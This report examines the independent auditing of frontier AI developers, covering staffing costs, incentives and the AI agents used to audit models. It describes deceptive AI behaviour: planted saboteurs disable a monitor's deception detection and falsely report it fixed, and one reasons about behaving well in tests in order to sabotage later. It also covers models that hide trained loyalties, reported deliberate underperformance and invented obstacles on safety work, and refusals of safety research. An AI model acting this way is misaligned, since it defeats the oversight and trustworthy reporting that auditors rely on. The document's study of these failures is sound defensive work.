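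Limits on the share of an audit firm's income that comes from one client would be hard to apply in such a small market. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. Even a firm that audited all eight developers for equal fees would get 12.5% of its fees from each, which is above a 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher limit, or having audit firms also take on other kinds of clients.

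Brundage and colleagues also list other possible payers, including insurers, large business customers and a pool run by a regulator. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has good reason to want an accurate audit. A business customer is more like KiK, and might prefer a quick pass if it already depends on the model. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Under the White House accord, each developer will instead hire its own auditor by then.

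Reputation may protect quality better in AI than it did in Gujarat, where a careless audit firm was one of dozens. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, but say recent American history shows that reputation isn't enough without oversight. Regulators can't easily settle the question by repeating the experiment with AI developers, because there are only about eight at the frontier, and even 473 plants were too few to test the four changes separately.

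### What the remedies would cost in auditor time

The table below uses the earlier example of eight developers, each with four engagements a year by teams of 15 working for eight weeks. Without any of these remedies, this work takes 96 full-time auditors. The table assumes that each person new to a developer needs a week to learn its systems.

| Remedy | Mainly addresses | Extra full-time auditors |
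|---|---|---|
| Assign a new firm to each developer every year | Incentives | 3 |
| Assign a new firm for every engagement | Incentives | 12 |
| Pay all auditors from a central pool | Incentives | None, but it needs administrators |
| Keep the firm but replace a third of each team every year | Familiarity | 1 |
| Repeat one engagement in five in full | Skill and incentives | 19 |
| Repeat the most important quarter of the work in one engagement in five | Skill and incentives | 5 |
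| Pay bonuses for accuracy | Incentives | None beyond the repeat checks |
| Give every auditor two more weeks of training a year | Skill | 5 |

Assigning an audit firm to a developer for at least a year makes sense because auditors need time to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues say the same of financial auditors learning a client's books. With yearly assignment, a central pool, partial repeat checks and more training, the field would need about 13 more auditors, or 14%. Most of this increase is for repeat checks and training, so a shortage of auditors isn't a good reason to let developers keep choosing their own.

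The people who repeat the work should not come from rival audit firms, which could gain by making a competitor look bad. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that repeated readings never audited those plants themselves. A government institute could repeat auditors' work for AI. The UK's AI Security Institute could probably spare five people for partial checks, but sparing 19 to repeat whole audits would seriously cut into its research.

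Accuracy bonuses are the riskiest remedy to copy. A pollution auditor and a checker measure the same chemical, so a large gap between their readings is good evidence that one is wrong. Two AI evaluators could wrongly agree that a model is safe because both used a test that the model had learned to recognise. A bonus for agreement would then reward their shared mistake and discourage auditors from trying new methods. Regulators could pay bonuses only for accuracy on facts that a second team can establish, such as whether the logs match the developer's account of an incident.

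## Whether AI tools can stretch a small workforce

Repeat checks and extra training would improve audits but take more auditors than the field has. Some researchers hope AI can do much of the missing work. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) warns that people working without AI may be unable to keep up as there are more models to audit and more to check in each. An AI agent can hold hundreds of test conversations at once. Researchers can also restart it with no memory of the answer to measure how often a method works, which they can't do with a person who has already seen the solution.

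AI tools already save auditors time. METR relied on them to work through the transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in. But so far the tools are much better at producing evidence than at interpreting it.

### Which tasks AI tools can do

| Task | What tools do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Generating tests | Write and code tests for a behaviour that a researcher has named | Decide what to look for |
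| Running tests | Simulate a setting and talk to the model in it | Check that the setting is realistic |
| Reading transcripts | Summarise and rank them | Read the most worrying ones |
| Checking documents | Can compare a policy with records, but with little evidence on accuracy | Find out what nobody wrote down |
| Watching for changes | Can track settings and model behaviour, though auditors don't yet do this routinely | Decide whether a change undermines an earlier conclusion |
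| Interviewing and concluding | Take notes and draft text | Nearly everything else |

Outside evaluators already use AI to read transcripts. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote out during tests. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions to reach that conclusion.

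It is harder to say how much time tools could save on reviewing documents. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that AI developers often keep incomplete records of how they build and test systems. A tool can find a contradiction between two files in seconds, but if nobody recorded a decision, an auditor has to ask the people who made it.

The automated monitoring that Brundage and colleagues want between audits is mostly still a proposal. Software that monitored a model's responses and settings could alert auditors when they need to return, so they wouldn't have to repeat a whole audit on a fixed date.

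### How an auditing agent works

Anthropic's *Petri* describes an open-source tool that uses one AI model to test another. A researcher writes an instruction in ordinary English, for example to find out whether a model would blackmail someone to protect its goals. The auditing model then makes a plan and builds a fictional setting, such as a company where the tested model oversees the email. It writes the tested model's background instructions, invents software tools for it to use, and makes up the results those tools return.

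The agent and the model under test then exchange messages. If the model does something unexpected, the agent can adapt, or go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. It can also write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue. At the end, a third AI model scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other concerning behaviour, and a person reads the transcripts that look worst. Petri can run many instructions in parallel, and Anthropic says that testing an idea takes only minutes of a researcher's time. The UK's AI Security Institute used an early version to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

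One of Petri's findings shows what work is left for people. Models acting as company employees sometimes tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders, even when the supposed wrongdoing was pouring clean water into the ocean. Petri found this behaviour quickly, but Anthropic's researchers still had to work out whether the models were reacting to harm or to the style of the story. They did this by changing one part of the scenario at a time.

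### What agents find in models with planted faults

Researchers measure these agents on models with known faults. In the 2025 study, Anthropic gave an agent the hidden-objective exercise that three of four human teams had solved. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea and stopped looking. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

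If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance of finding the objective, at least one would find it about 75% of the time. But a person or another agent would then have to recognise the right answer among ten reports, which limits how much pooling helps.

Two other agents in the study had narrower jobs. One built tests for behaviours that researchers specified, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other looked for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to check. A reader commenting on the study noted that the agents had missed a model that did research badly on purpose, one of the faults an auditor would most want to catch.

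Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and then not to admit it. An agent questioned each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Giving it Petri's transcripts lowered this slightly, to 30.9%, partly because Petri's standard scenarios focus on sabotage. The best tool had a second model write many varied openings for the tested version to continue, and raised success to 58.0%.

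Results varied widely around that average. The same tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped far less when the models had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so current models might well do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents sometimes had the right evidence and couldn't tell it from noise.

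AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms because every model in it has a planted fault. In a real audit, false alarms could use up much of the time a tool saves. Suppose a tool checks for 200 behaviours, ten of which are present. If it finds 58% of those ten and wrongly reports 10% of the 190 that are absent, it will report about six real problems and 19 false ones. Auditors would have to investigate all 25 reports and would still miss the other four real problems.

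A smaller experiment did include harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two that hadn't had this training. When a person asked one saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, it switched off the monitor's deception detection and reported that the monitor was fixed.

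| Auditor | Saboteurs found | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 1 of 3 | None clearly |
| Agent and one person, in two hours | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The agent had nearly always scored the incriminating transcripts correctly, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them. For example, if 20 out of 2,000 transcripts score 9 for sabotage and the others average 2, the overall average rises only to 2.07. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

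One expert, Bowman, correctly sorted five models in an afternoon, which is encouraging for a small workforce. But he does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, and the saboteurs made no effort to hide. Random guessing would also sort all five correctly about 3% of the time.

### Evidence on judgement

An audit often depends on evidence that reasonable people could interpret differently. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

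Current models do poorly on a related kind of judgement, which is deciding which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices with those of experienced researchers, using only the 92 pairs on which a researcher had a strong preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers would agree on an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

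Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. After discussing them in pairs, they agreed 68% of the time on the preferences they felt strongly about. Some of the earlier disagreements arose because one person had misread the text. Audit teams may therefore need to keep two people on important judgements, even if one person with good tools could finish the work.

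Choosing a research proposal is different from judging a developer's safeguards, but models also fall short on more ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tests them on tasks its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging 82%, so progress is fast. But the models struggled to pick out the most important findings and preferred their own work to better work by people. An auditor who used the same model to write and check a report could easily miss a mistake.

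Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. This seems to conflict with the 88% success rate in Anthropic's study, but the results probably differ because Anthropic's researchers had already chosen what to measure, whereas METR left that choice to the models.

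### Whether longer tasks will close the gap

The best argument that tools will soon do much more comes from METR's "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment and colleagues found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

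One auditor working full-time on an eight-week engagement puts in about 320 hours. If METR's time horizon trend continued, the horizon would reach that length around the end of 2027. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time held up well, but that a plausible error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. That would move the date about four months earlier or later.

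A bigger problem is that METR's long tasks have answers that can be checked. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research work, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The estimated lengths are 33 times those of the tasks OpenAI's models can do. If auditing lagged the trend by the same factor, the date would slip by five doublings, or 18 months, to the middle of 2029. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would push the date back further.

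Even then, a model that completes a task half the time isn't ready to sign an audit, but it could still be very useful for work that a person can check quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, and the best methods worked. Public tests already existed for all ten, so the agents could measure their progress, whereas auditors usually have no such score to aim for.

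### Models that behave differently in tests

More automated testing doesn't help much if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Ten thousand test conversations give a more precise picture than a hundred, but both only show how the model behaves in a simulated company with invented emails.

In the Transluce experiment that Krywko describes, models were more cautious with AI lab employees. This suggests that auditors should vary who the user appears to be, which AI tools make easy. The experiment didn't test whether models act differently when they suspect they are being tested.

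Treutlein and colleagues recorded a clearer example. In a simulated exercise, an employee ordered one of the saboteurs to release a model without permission. The saboteur's private reasoning included its hidden goal, the possibility that the situation was a test, and the idea that behaving well in a test might earn it more freedom for real sabotage later. It then correctly refused the order. An auditor or scoring tool that saw only the refusal would have given it a good mark.

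OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges the problem. It warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and advises readers to consider how aware the model was of being evaluated. An auditor can partly get around this by studying records of real use, but only if the developer provides them.

### Tools from the company under audit

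Most of the auditing agents described here come from Anthropic and run on Claude. An outside auditor who used them on a Claude model would depend on the developer for the test, the agent that runs it and the model that scores the results. In Anthropic's first trial of Petri on 14 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of GPT-5. That may well be correct, and anyone can inspect Petri's code, but a sceptical reader would want another organisation to repeat the trial with a different model as the judge.

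Models may also do safety work badly. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part. An auditor would at least notice a refusal. SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), an AI-written summary of an OpenAI report, says GPT-6 Astra completed 40% fewer tasks when they were framed as safety research, and sometimes invented obstacles. If that is right, an auditor could mistake poor work by the tool for a clean result.

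Auditors can reduce these risks by running important tests with models from two developers and investigating where the results differ. Both models could still miss the same problems, since developers train them in similar ways. Auditors can also try each tool on models with known faults before trusting it. Sheshadri and colleagues have released such models, so a small audit firm wouldn't need to build its own.

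### What trainees could lose

Running tests and reading transcripts are good jobs for beginners, but tools are taking over both. Nobody seems to have measured how this affects training in AI auditing, but it could slow the field's growth. If tools removed 30% of the work of a team with five senior auditors and ten trainees, and all of it came from the trainees, the firm would need only five or six trainees, or about 1.1 per senior auditor instead of two. With the same assumptions as the starting case for training, the field's growth would fall from 46% to about 22% a year.

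A firm could avoid this by keeping its trainees and taking on more audits, but it would still have to make sure the trainees learned. If they only approve what a tool has flagged, they may never learn to spot what it missed.

One solution is to have trainees read a random sample of transcripts before they see the tool's scores. This would take up some of the time the tool saves, but it would also show how often the tool misses a problem. Trainees can also practice on models with planted faults without needing access to a developer, and a senior auditor can mark their work quickly because the answers are known.

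### How much labour tools could save

The following calculation is illustrative. If tools halve the hours for 60% of an engagement and leave the other 40% unchanged, the total falls by 30%:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7

The earlier staffing estimate was 96 full-time auditors, assuming eight developers, four engagements each and teams of 15 working for eight weeks. If tools halved the hours needed for 60% of the work, the estimate would fall to 67. If auditors had to spend more time checking the tools' output, so that this work took three-quarters of the original hours, the saving would fall from 30% to 15%.

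More frequent releases could cancel the saving. The estimate covers one compliance audit and three risk evaluations per developer each year. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). OpenAI then published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, a pace of five to six major releases a year.

| What tools do | Risk evaluations per developer a year | Full-time auditors needed |
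|---|---|---|
| No help | 3 | 96 |
| Halve the hours for 60% of the work | 3 | 67 |
| Halve the hours for 60% of the work | 5 | 101 |
| Halve the hours for 60% of the work | 6 | 118 |
| Do 60% of the work with no human time | 3 | 38 |
| Do 60% of the work with no human time | 6 | 67 |

The last two rows show that however good the tools become at their share of the work, people still have to do the remaining 40%, and that work grows with every release.

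Stronger models can also take more work to evaluate. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR has had to build longer tasks because most of those it first used to measure time horizons took people eight hours or less. To score a model on the longer tasks, METR needs to know how long people take to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours, which is as much time as two auditors have for engagements in a year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because of limited capacity, METR may measure new models late or skip some.

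Skipping a release that looks minor would be risky. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no clear jump in the model's biological abilities. But an early version, tested with its external filters off, rarely refused to help evade the screening meant to catch misuse of biology, although earlier models had refused in similar tests. SecureBio then had to test an updated version from OpenAI, which refused every such request. SecureBio had first received access to the model on October 26 and got updated versions on November 6, a week before its final report.
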